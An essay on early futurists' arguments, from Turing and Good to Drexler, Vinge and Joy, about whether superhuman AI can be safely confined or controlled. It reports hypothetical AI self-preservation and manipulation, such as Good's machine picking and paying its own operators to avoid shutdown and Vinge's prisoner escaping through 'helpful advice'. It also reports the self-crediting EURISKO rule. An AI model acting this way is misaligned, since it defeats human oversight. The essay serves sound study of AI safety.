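# Early futurists on the dangers of strong AI and the possibility of absolute safeguards

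## What the futurists meant by strong AI and by absolute safeguards

Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, a small group of technology futurists argued about whether people could protect themselves from machines more intelligent than humans. The group included the engineer K. Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientists Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They mostly agreed that such machines were coming but disagreed about whether anyone could confine one or give it decent goals, and Joy doubted that people should build them at all. Several of them concluded that no protection could be complete. How alarming that conclusion is depends on what counts as complete.

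### Two senses of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle used the phrase "strong AI" first, for a claim about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, which holds that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He thought strong AI was false and argued against it with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that lets him match symbols by their shapes. With practice, he gives answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

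In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean machine intelligence that matches and then exceeds human intelligence. His definition concerns what machines can do, and he discussed whether they are conscious in a separate chapter.

Kurzweil's sense of "strong AI" is the one that matters for safeguards, because a machine that can design a weapon or talk a guard into opening a door is dangerous whether or not it understands anything. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed Searle among the critics whose arguments, if valid, might mean that superhuman machines never arrive. But Searle's Chinese room argument gives little support to that conclusion, because Searle grants that the machine performs flawlessly and denies only that it understands.

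### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry is much older than the futurists. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the discussion site Less Wrong, traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler. In 1863, Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying them all.

The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar forecast from actual knowledge of computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said, in a line quoted by lukeprog, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also mentioned a safeguard that year, in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019). Turing supposed that people might keep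 the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he expected our species to feel humbled even so.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why being able to switch a machine off might not help. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) started from draughts programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had written them. He saw two problems in this.

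One problem is speed, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. People can therefore have full power to stop it and still not know that they should. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. The other problem is giving the machine the right purpose. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, he suggested, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A learning machine trained on a badly scored war game could achieve a winning score through actions that would destroy the country in a real war. If people cannot interfere once a machine is running, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also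 doubted that anybody could have a machine that was both completely intelligent and completely obedient, which is what he said masters had wanted from slaves.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that the later writers took over. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. (Later writers say "superintelligence" for nearly the same thing.) The argument has three steps:

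1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The whole question of safety lies in that proviso, but a Gizmodo article noted that people who quote the passage usually leave it out. Kurzweil's quotation, for example, stops just before it.

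As early as 1959, according to lukeprog, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. He said the machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could pick older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He advised watching the machine's motivation, as one does with politicians.

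Futurists also used "singularity" in different senses. Vinge used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our old models of the future stop working. He described four possible routes to it: AI itself, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat the singularity as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil uses the word more broadly, for a period of very fast change in which people merge with their technology. This affects the safety argument, because someone who expects to merge with the machines has less reason to see them as an opponent.

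### The people and their dates

| Person | Profession | Main text | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| K. Eric Drexler | Engineer | *Engines of Creation* (1986) | Superhuman intelligence in the near future, by Vinge's account |
| Hans Moravec | Roboticist | *Mind Children* (1988) | Hardware equal to the brain in 10 to 40 years, as Vinge reported in 1993 |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician, computer scientist and novelist | *Technological Singularity* (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
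| Bill Joy | Computer scientist | *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) | Exponential progress, as Kurzweil also expected |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI researcher | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | An intelligence explosion |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Human level by 2029 |

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that nobody could tell their intelligence from a person's. The publisher's note in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives the year as 2029.

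These dates rest on little more than trends in hardware and a judgment about software. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge repeated a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, and he named fixed dates so that readers could hold him to them. At a 1992 workshop he described, one minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority's view of the computing power of single neurons implied that those computers fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. The arguments about safeguards mostly hold even if the dates are wrong, though a wrong date changes how long people have to prepare.

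### Five kinds of protection

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an advanced AI from causing serious harm. The futurists argued over five kinds.

Confinement means cutting the machine off from the world, physically or digitally, and using only the results it produces. Drexler defended confinement, but Vinge thought it was hopeless.

Built-in rules are fixed commands or prohibitions placed in the machine, and Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the standard example. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog summarises, contains an early objection to such rules. Its robots have the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising the people who resist. The robots follow their rule, but it fails to capture what its makers wanted, which is also the problem in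 Wiener's bottle factory example.

Goal design is meant to make restraint unnecessary by giving a machine goals that do not involve causing harm. Good's 1959 remark is an early version of this idea. Yudkowsky later used the term "friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay benevolent while it improves itself. Keeping the goals benevolent is the hard part if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, because the machine that ends up with the power would be many redesigns away from the one people built.

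Relinquishment is Joy's word for giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous. He and Kurzweil discussed three of these under the initials GNR: genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for them included strong AI. Kurzweil distinguished broad relinquishment, such as Butler's wish to give up machines altogether, from a fine-grained version that gives up only specific dangerous designs and lets the rest of the field continue. Anyone who favours relinquishment also has to answer Good's opening sentence, since going without superintelligence may carry dangers of its own. Moravec argued in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that a deadly virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later, and that a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving it.

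Developers of defensive technology assume that somebody will build the dangerous thing anyway, so they make tools that detect it, block it or repair the damage, as antivirus software does for computer viruses. Kurzweil devoted much of a chapter to this approach.

Turing's power switch is a form of what people now call oversight, in which humans, or AI systems they trust, check what an AI does and stop it when necessary. It does not fit any of the five exactly.

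### Impossible, improbable, or unlikely as far as anyone can tell

An engineer who says that one of these safeguards works might mean that it makes harm impossible, without exception. This is absolute assurance, and a measure that provides it is an absolute safeguard. People do sometimes achieve it. Wiener used noughts and crosses as his example of a game with a complete theory. A player can examine every line of play and prepare a defence against each, so a correctly written program never loses. He denied that chess, draughts, business or war had a complete theory of this kind. Even in noughts and crosses, the certainty covers only the game itself, not actions outside it such as an opponent tipping over the table.

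She might instead mean that harm has a stated small probability, say 0.1% a year. Claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that requires roughly 3,000 years of operation without a failure (or one year for 3,000 similar machines), because a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.1% a year. Valve makers can collect such a record, but nobody can for the first superintelligence, so any number for it has to come from a theory of how the machine works or from somebody's judgment.

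Or she might mean only that harm is unlikely as far as anyone can tell. Competent people have looked for ways in which the safeguard could fail, they have fixed the ones they found, and they can think of no others, but they have no probability that they could defend. Call this practical assurance. Engineers often set it out in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Where good failure data exist, a safety case can include probabilities too.)

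Even a small yearly risk makes failure likely if people run it for long enough. Suppose again, as an illustration, that the chance of failure is 0.1% every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through 50 years without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, which leaves roughly a 4.9% chance of at least one failure. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. If ten independent systems each carry the same risk for 50 years, the chance that at least one fails is about 39%.

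These figures partly explain the appeal of absolute safeguards. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to near certainty. But this assumes the risk stays constant. If people learn from experience and halve the risk each year, starting from 0.1%, the total over all future time never exceeds 0.2%. So a safeguard that isn't absolute can still keep the danger low permanently if it improves fast enough.

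To deny that harm is impossible is to say that it could happen in at least one way, however rarely. A lock that one burglar in a billion can open and a lock that every second burglar can open are both less than absolute, though the first is far safer. Even if no safeguard is absolute, then, the other two claims may still hold: the probability of harm may still be tiny, and careful people may still have good grounds to think it unlikely. Rejecting those claims requires a separate argument about likelihood.

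Some of the early arguments claim only that safeguards could fail, while others claim that people are likely to lose control. Good's story about the hand-picked operators describes one way in which a power switch could fail, and he gave no odds. Turing made the much stronger claim that people should expect the machines to take control. Vinge also made a strong claim in his case against confinement, since he thought a confined machine would almost certainly escape given time. Kurzweil's statement that no protection is absolute, taken by itself, means only that any protection could fail.

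Practical assurance that a machine is safe "as far as anyone can tell" is weaker when the machine is cleverer than the people checking it. Wiener's point about speed applies here, because if people understand what the machine is doing only after it has finished, even honest and thorough checkers can miss a problem. There may also be no chance to learn from a failure. When Wiener's bottle manufacturer loses his business, other manufacturers learn from it, but in 1959 Good counted the extermination of the human race among the possible outcomes, which would leave nobody to improve the safeguard.

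## Drexler, Vinge and Moravec on containing superhuman machines, 1986–1999

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described two technologies that could cause accidents nobody would survive to learn from: advanced AI and the assembler, a molecular machine that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of itself. If assemblers copied themselves without limit, he thought, they could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the "gray goo problem". The danger from AI was less direct. Depending on their goals, AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace us.

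In the two chapters where he sets out his defences, Drexler proposes sealed containers only for assemblers, which are much easier to confine than AI because they don't plan escapes. For AI, he relies mostly on systems with many parts that check one another. Vinge nevertheless later credited him with the view that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results.

### Sealed laboratories and active shields

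Drexler's sealed laboratory is the size of a thumb and plugs into a home computer. A sphere at one end has many layers around a work space no wider than a human hair. From the outside in, these are sensors, a thick diamond shell, insulation, a small demolition charge, a second shell and more sensors. If anything breaks through the sensors from either side, the charge burns the contents at almost the temperature of the Sun's surface, and the thick diamond shell holds in the blast.

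The user steers the assemblers from the computer and watches the results on a screen, so information leaves the laboratory but no device does. If a design looks useful, the public reviews its safety, and "limited assemblers" then make it outside. (A limited assembler makes only what its programmers have told it to make, and copies itself a fixed number of times or never.)

Drexler claimed that people could build even voracious replicators in these laboratories "in complete safety", which is a claim of an absolute safeguard. This is fairly plausible for assemblers, because the protective layers are about a million times the size of the contents and nobody would have designed the contents to escape. Engineers could also make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, or give them a counter that stops them after a set number of copies.

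The same container would be less secure against a superhuman AI. The laboratory lets information out on purpose, so the AI could offer a harmful design that looks harmless to every reviewer. Public review helps only if the reviewers understand the design, and Wiener had already doubted that people could keep up with far simpler machines.

Even for assemblers, Drexler saw walls mainly as a way to gain time. He expected other groups to develop their own assemblers sooner or later, and he thought no fixed wall would hold against "organized malice" on a large scale. For permanent defence he proposed "active shields", machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells and attack dangerous replicators. He admitted that the period before the shields were ready would be dangerous, because a replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than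 an immune system. During that period, whoever was in the lead would have to stay there and hide how they had made the first assemblers, while engineers tested trial shields against trial replicators in sealed laboratories.

Drexler argued by analogy that shields can work. Cells fight off viruses, bodies fight off bacteria and police forces deal with criminals, even though the attackers have had as long to adapt as the defenders. The defenders are on home ground, with prepared positions and plenty of allies. He conceded that such defences have often failed, but he understated how much this matters. A species can survive losing many of its members to disease, but if a single replicator could destroy all life, the shield must never fail badly even once.

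Drexler made his strongest claim about shields when he brought in AI. He argued that if the leading group had automated engineers a million times faster than people and ran them for a year, it could put a million years of engineering into designing shields. It might then develop "a reliable shield against all physically possible threats". He was right to say only that it "may", because nobody knows how to list all such threats. The plan is also circular, because people would need to trust the superhuman AI engineers before the shield existed, so the shield can't be what makes those engineers safe.

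### Machines that check one another

Drexler's case for trusting AI systems starts from a bridge. Suppose that the bridge needs five cables, that each cable breaks at random about once a year, and that a crew takes a day to replace it. With exactly five cables, the bridge falls after a couple of months. With six, it falls only if two break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair breaks on a given day is (1/365)², so the daily risk is about 1 in 8,900 and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten cables, six would have to break on the same day, and the average life rises to roughly 30 billion years. (Drexler's own figures are about ten years and over ten million years. A note in the online edition mentions that a reader found a problem with his arithmetic, but he erred on the cautious side.)

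All of this assumes that the cables fail independently. If a storm strong enough to snap every cable comes once a century, the bridge will last about a century, however many cables it has. Drexler wrote that a dozen spare parts do no good if they share a design error. His remedy was "design diversity", in which several programmers each write their own program for the same job, and the programs run side by side and vote on the answer.

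In the same year as Drexler's book, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the independence assumption. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. People tend to find the same things hard, so they make some of the same mistakes. Voting can still help, but much less than the bridge arithmetic suggests.

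Drexler applied the idea to AI. He pictured an AI system as many simple parts, some of which propose ideas while others criticise them and reject most of them. A part that rejects actions on ethical grounds would act as a conscience. Whole AI systems would also check and balance one another, as the branches of a government do. Since they could think a million times faster than people, they would have plenty of time for second thoughts. He concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards". He added in a note that not all of them need to be trustworthy, as long as some are and help people plan precautions against the rest.

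Human standards of trustworthiness are not very high. Trusted people have emptied bank accounts and staged coups, and the damage was limited partly because they were not much cleverer than everybody else. Somebody also has to find out which AI systems are trustworthy, and an example in Drexler's own book shows why this could be difficult. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford, generated rules of thumb and rated how valuable each one was. One rule got the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable new conjecture. Lenat noticed and added rules to remove such parasites. He could do that because he was much cleverer than the program, an advantage that an inspector of superhuman systems would not have.

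Redundancy can make hardware failures about as rare as anyone is willing to pay for, and it gives some protection against design errors if the designs really are different. Drexler had grounds for hope that an AI's goals would be decent, but he didn't claim a guarantee.

### How long a prisoner has to think

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and argued for this with a thought experiment. He imagined a person locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, whose keepers think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could almost certainly find a way to escape. The version of the essay he gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993 adds that the prisoner would do this by offering the keepers helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free.

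Drexler had estimated the same factor of a million in 1986 by comparing brains with electronics. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He imagined a block of circuitry the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts, that would do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds.

At that million-to-one ratio, one day outside gives the prisoner about 2,740 years, and a keeper's one-hour absence gives it 114 years. If the prisoner needed five years to plan an escape, its keepers would have less than three minutes to notice.

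But speed only gives you more time to think. That is enough for some jobs, such as searching the guards' software for a mistake, but it helps much less with learning about the guards themselves, because their replies still arrive at their own pace. If they send one reply a day, you wait 2,740 years for each one. You can prepare for every answer you can imagine, but you can't try a thousand approaches on a real guard to see which one works.

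Extra speed also does little against some locks. A confined AI trying every key to a digital lock needs twice as long for each bit added to the key. A million is about 2²⁰, so adding 20 bits cancels a million-fold speed-up. Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments on Vinge's essay from 13 people. One of them, the physicist Michael Nielsen, made the more general point that computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently, and that a superhuman AI would face the same limit.

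Real prisoners usually escape through an unlocked window or with the help of a sympathetic guard, rather than by guessing the key. Vinge assumed that some such way out exists and that a prisoner will find it with enough thought. This is a safe assumption for an ordinary building or computer network, since people keep finding flaws in both, but his only support for it was the example of the house.

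The machine's operators can also slow it down. They could run it for a few seconds, stop it and spend a month studying what it wrote. This would take away most of the advantage that Vinge described, but also most of the benefit they built the machine for. Letting out less information has the same drawback, and a machine whose output nobody reads is useless, even though it is perfectly confined. Careful operators therefore have to settle for a much less useful machine, and whether they will do so depends on what their rivals are doing.

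Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would be different in quality, which he illustrated with a dog. Run a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, and you probably won't get a single human insight out of it. He thought that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the real future, yet his argument about the house concerns only the weak kind. (He expected a weakly superhuman machine to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. This is little comfort to the keepers, since three weeks would be over 57,000 years for the machine.)

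The keepers of a strongly superhuman machine can check the walls around it only against the methods of escape they can think of. A dog guarding a person could do the same, and it wouldn't think of the telephone. Practical assurance is therefore worth little here, however careful the keepers are. Still, some defences hold against any opponent. For example, no amount of intelligence will beat Wiener's program at noughts and crosses. Vinge gave good reasons to distrust a box around a useful machine, but he didn't show that every box must fail.

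### Asimov's laws and the price of obedience

Vinge treated built-in rules as another kind of confinement. He thought any rules strict enough to be effective would also make a machine clearly less able than unrestrained versions, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines.

The obvious target was Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second.

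In the NASA version, Vinge used Asimov's laws as his example and dwelt on the idea's appeal. He asked readers to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities, who could grant their every safe wish ("whatever that means", he added) and still have 99.9% of its time free. The shorter text, apparently the one that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, makes nearly the same objection to rules but mentions Asimov only in the reading list. The cut doesn't affect the logic, but it hides how much Vinge liked the dream he was rejecting and removes his aside about the meaning of "safe".

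Vinge granted that strict rules could be effective, but objected that they would make a machine "clearly inferior" to unrestrained ones. He did not say how much ability would be lost, and the strength of his objection depends on the amount. Many buyers will prefer a restrained machine if it loses 2% of its ability, since the owner of a dangerous machine is usually close enough to be hurt by it, but few will if it loses 90%. It also depends on who gets hurt. Drivers pay for brakes because they would be in the crash themselves, but governments have often had to force factory owners to stop poisoning rivers, because other people drink the water.

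The information systems consultant Roger Clarke asked whether such rules would work at all, a question Vinge had skipped. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about controlling semi-autonomous machines. In the stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' brains so that it should never occur to a robot to break them. Things still go wrong because a robot has to work out what the words of the laws mean.

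Clarke collected many examples. Someone orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism of a vital experiment. A mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. The word "human" causes more serious trouble. Designers could give a robot a narrow definition, based on skin colour or accent for instance, and the First Law would then not protect anyone outside it. A robot could also widen the definition, as in one story where a robot concludes that its companion robot is human and more fit to give orders than the other humans.

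Robots also need judgment to apply the laws at all. Nearly everything a robot could do carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that took the First Law literally could hardly move. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law forbids both injuring her and leaving her there, so the robot has to weigh one harm against the other. Human orders raise similar difficulties because they can come from children, criminals and decent people who don't understand what they are asking for.

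In the second part of the article, published in January 1994, Clarke concluded that the stories taken together refute the idea they started from, that people can reliably control robots with a set of rules. Asimov chose cases in which the laws fail because those make good plots, and he said himself that the laws were just ambiguous enough to keep him supplied with stories. Engineers therefore can't use the stories to estimate how often such rules would fail. But the difficulties with "harm" and "human" don't depend on the plots, and anyone who writes a rule in ordinary language will face them.

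Clarke's analysis also supports Vinge's premise that strict rules make a machine less capable. A robot that obeyed the First Law to the letter would be safe because it did almost nothing. To make it useful, engineers have to let it judge how much risk is tolerable and whose orders count, and its safety then depends mostly on that judgment. The problem of meaning also arises if engineers give the machine good goals instead. Yudkowsky pointed out in his contribution to Hanson's collection that the goal "serve humans" is no protection if "humans" can come to mean robots.

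### Whether anyone could stop the race

Vinge's objection to rules assumes that rivals will build the unrestrained machine anyway. He thought that governments could not prevent this even if they all understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

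This argument skips a step. If all the world's governments enforce a ban, the only "someone else" is a person breaking it in secret. Drexler considered that case in 1986 and gave better reasons for pessimism. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large facilities, so inspectors know what to look for. Computing leads to AI in small steps, each profitable, with no natural place for negotiators to draw the line. Software is also intangible, and he didn't see how anyone could be sure that no hacker in a basement was close to a breakthrough. If only the democracies gave up the research, a more repressive state would take the lead.

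Drexler did not think a permanent ban on AI research strictly impossible. An immensely powerful and stable world state could enforce one everywhere, but he considered such a state a "bloodcurdling" danger in itself. He was willing to postpone particular dangers until the defences were ready. Vinge's view of hardware also leaves room for delay, since he expected self-aware machines to need computers substantially more powerful than the brain. Governments can find such computers while they are huge and expensive, but once they are cheap, Drexler's hacker becomes a real problem. Neither writer estimated how many years such a delay might last. Whether competition has defeated restraint among AI developers has to be judged from the record since 2015.

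Vinge thought that because people will start the transition to superhuman intelligence, they may be able to choose better initial conditions for it. He explored intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building separate minds. For example, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped that amplification would turn out to be clearly safer, but he admitted that he couldn't show it. He warned that amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder because humans evolved to see competition as deadly.

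### Objections from 1998: how fast, and how strange

Hanson had invited 34 people to comment, and 13 replied. After Vinge answered them, the discussion continued for two weeks on a mailing list. Eight of the critics later published a version as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Few of the 13 said much about confinement, but many doubted that superhuman minds would transform the world almost overnight, or that people could know nothing about such minds in advance. Both doubts affect safety, because a slow change gives people time to correct mistakes, and keepers who understand a machine a little have a better chance of checking it.

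Hanson argued that intelligence gets harder to improve as it increases. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers improve quickly at the start and slowly afterwards. IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century, and better computers made chip designers far more productive without making chips improve any faster. On this view, a jump in intelligence produces a one-off jump in output, and growth doesn't keep accelerating. This is a serious objection to Good's intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring for the keepers in Vinge's story, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do has the equivalent of 2,740 years of their thinking time each day, even if it never designs a successor.

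The philosopher Max More granted that human-level AI would come but predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He noted that firms had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show. More made an exception for the case in which advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrive first. Drexler had described that case, with AI systems running a million experiments at once. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford also expected superhuman beings to depend on everybody else for physical power. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

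Others questioned whether superhuman machines would want or be able to take over. Nielsen observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that humans and bacteria both have a claim to dominate the Earth because they mostly want different things from it. This is reassuring about machines with modest or unusual goals, although bacteria survive us because they are everywhere and hard to kill, which people are not. Anders Sandberg argued that a single group with a new technology could gain total power only if it were far enough ahead to detect and block every competing project, and willing to use its power even against desperate counterattacks. He thought this unlikely, because rivals and early prototypes would exist by then.

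Nick Bostrom objected to the claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable. He argued that if nobody could know anything about it, nobody would have reason to prefer one path to it over another, and all safety advice would be pointless. Hanson added that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, but people can think abstractly and can probably grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own.

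Vinge still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. In this view, the part of a superhuman mind that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Guards could then understand the machine's decisions better than its reasons for them, but would still have trouble judging its advice.

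He still expected a very fast transition, though he agreed that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for it. His example of a deadly outcome was an arms race between two states that each believe the first to achieve superintelligence will win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the last hours they take very big risks. He thought this might cause a real extinction. In such a race, careful confinement would be one of the first precautions the states abandoned.

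### Moravec's successors

Moravec expected machines to outcompete people without having to escape or rebel. In *Robot* (1999) he argued that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. For example, after a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all the southern marsupials. He thought robots would displace people in the same way in a completely free market, because robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond what people could afford.

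Neither confinement nor Asimov's laws would obviously help here. The robots have to be free to run the economy, and most legal systems don't treat outbidding someone for land as an injury. People could gradually lose the means to live even if everyone followed the rules.

Moravec simplified the biology. South America had native placental mammals as well as marsupials, and some southern animals, including armadillos and opossums, moved north and are still there. Sandberg had mentioned an economic counterargument in 1998, that by the law of comparative advantage even a far more capable group gains by trading with a less capable one. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the less capable group earns enough to eat. People who own land or shares in the robot industries would have income from them, but those who live on wages would be in the position that Moravec feared.

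Moravec saw some breathing room for humans because real markets are not completely free. Governments could tax robot industries to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time, and pass laws requiring the robots to be nice. Vinge summarised a related scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is ruthless everywhere else. Vinge also saw a problem with any such division of territory. Even if the most powerful minds preferred to live somewhere exotic, such as the surface of a neutron star, "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind with us.

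Another difficulty with taxation is that the taxpayers would be cleverer and richer than the tax collectors, and by Moravec's own reasoning the gap would keep growing. He didn't claim the arrangement would last for ever. In *Mind Children* (1988) he had compared intelligent machines to children who support their parents for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while the parents quietly fade away. He accepted this because he saw the machines as our descendants and expected them to preserve almost everything worth keeping about us.

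One can accept Moravec's forecast without sharing his calm about it. If the machines that survive are the ones that compete best for matter and energy, they may have no reason to preserve anything of ours, and Moravec argued much less for the idea that they would than for the idea that they would displace us. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a similar forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997) and presented it as a warning. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines that become more intelligent than people will dominate people. Joy, who quoted both Moravec and Drexler in 2000, proposed giving up the research, which neither of them had suggested.

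## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies, 2000–2004

Joy's warning drew far more attention than Drexler's or Vinge's, largely because he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In April 2000 he argued in *Wired*, a magazine usually enthusiastic about new technology, that people should give up some of it. By July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, was writing about the "buzz" around the article and Joy's appearance on CNN.

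### How Joy came to write the essay

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with Searle after a conference session. Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from their panel. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was telling him it was a near-term possibility.

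Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because this brought better results. Eventually the system would be too complicated for people to run, and turning it off "would amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. On this reasoning, Turing's power switch would fail as a safeguard even if no machine were hostile, because people would depend on the machines too much to use a switch that still worked.

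Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, which forecast that robots would displace people in a free market. He flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer he admired, what he thought. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Until then, Joy had expected chip progress to reach physical limits around 2010. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030. When he reread *Engines of Creation*, he found some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

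### What Joy thought was new

Joy's main worry was self-replication, because one escaped microbe or nanomachine can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought the GNR technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need little equipment and no rare materials, so individuals and small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". While governments had developed most of the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, companies were developing GNR for profit and under pressure from competitors.

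The argument from replication fits genetics and nanotechnology better than robotics. Joy wrote that an intelligent robot is "only a small step" from a robot species, but a robot that copies itself needs metals, chips and factories. Software copies itself much more easily. Joy dismissed runaway copying over computer networks as a nuisance that at worst takes down the network, although a strong AI would be software and could spread that way.

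Joy also drew on his own career. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, but, he wrote, "they are not nearly there yet". He concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. This is only one engineer's experience, but it bears on how likely failure is, a question missing from many of the early arguments.

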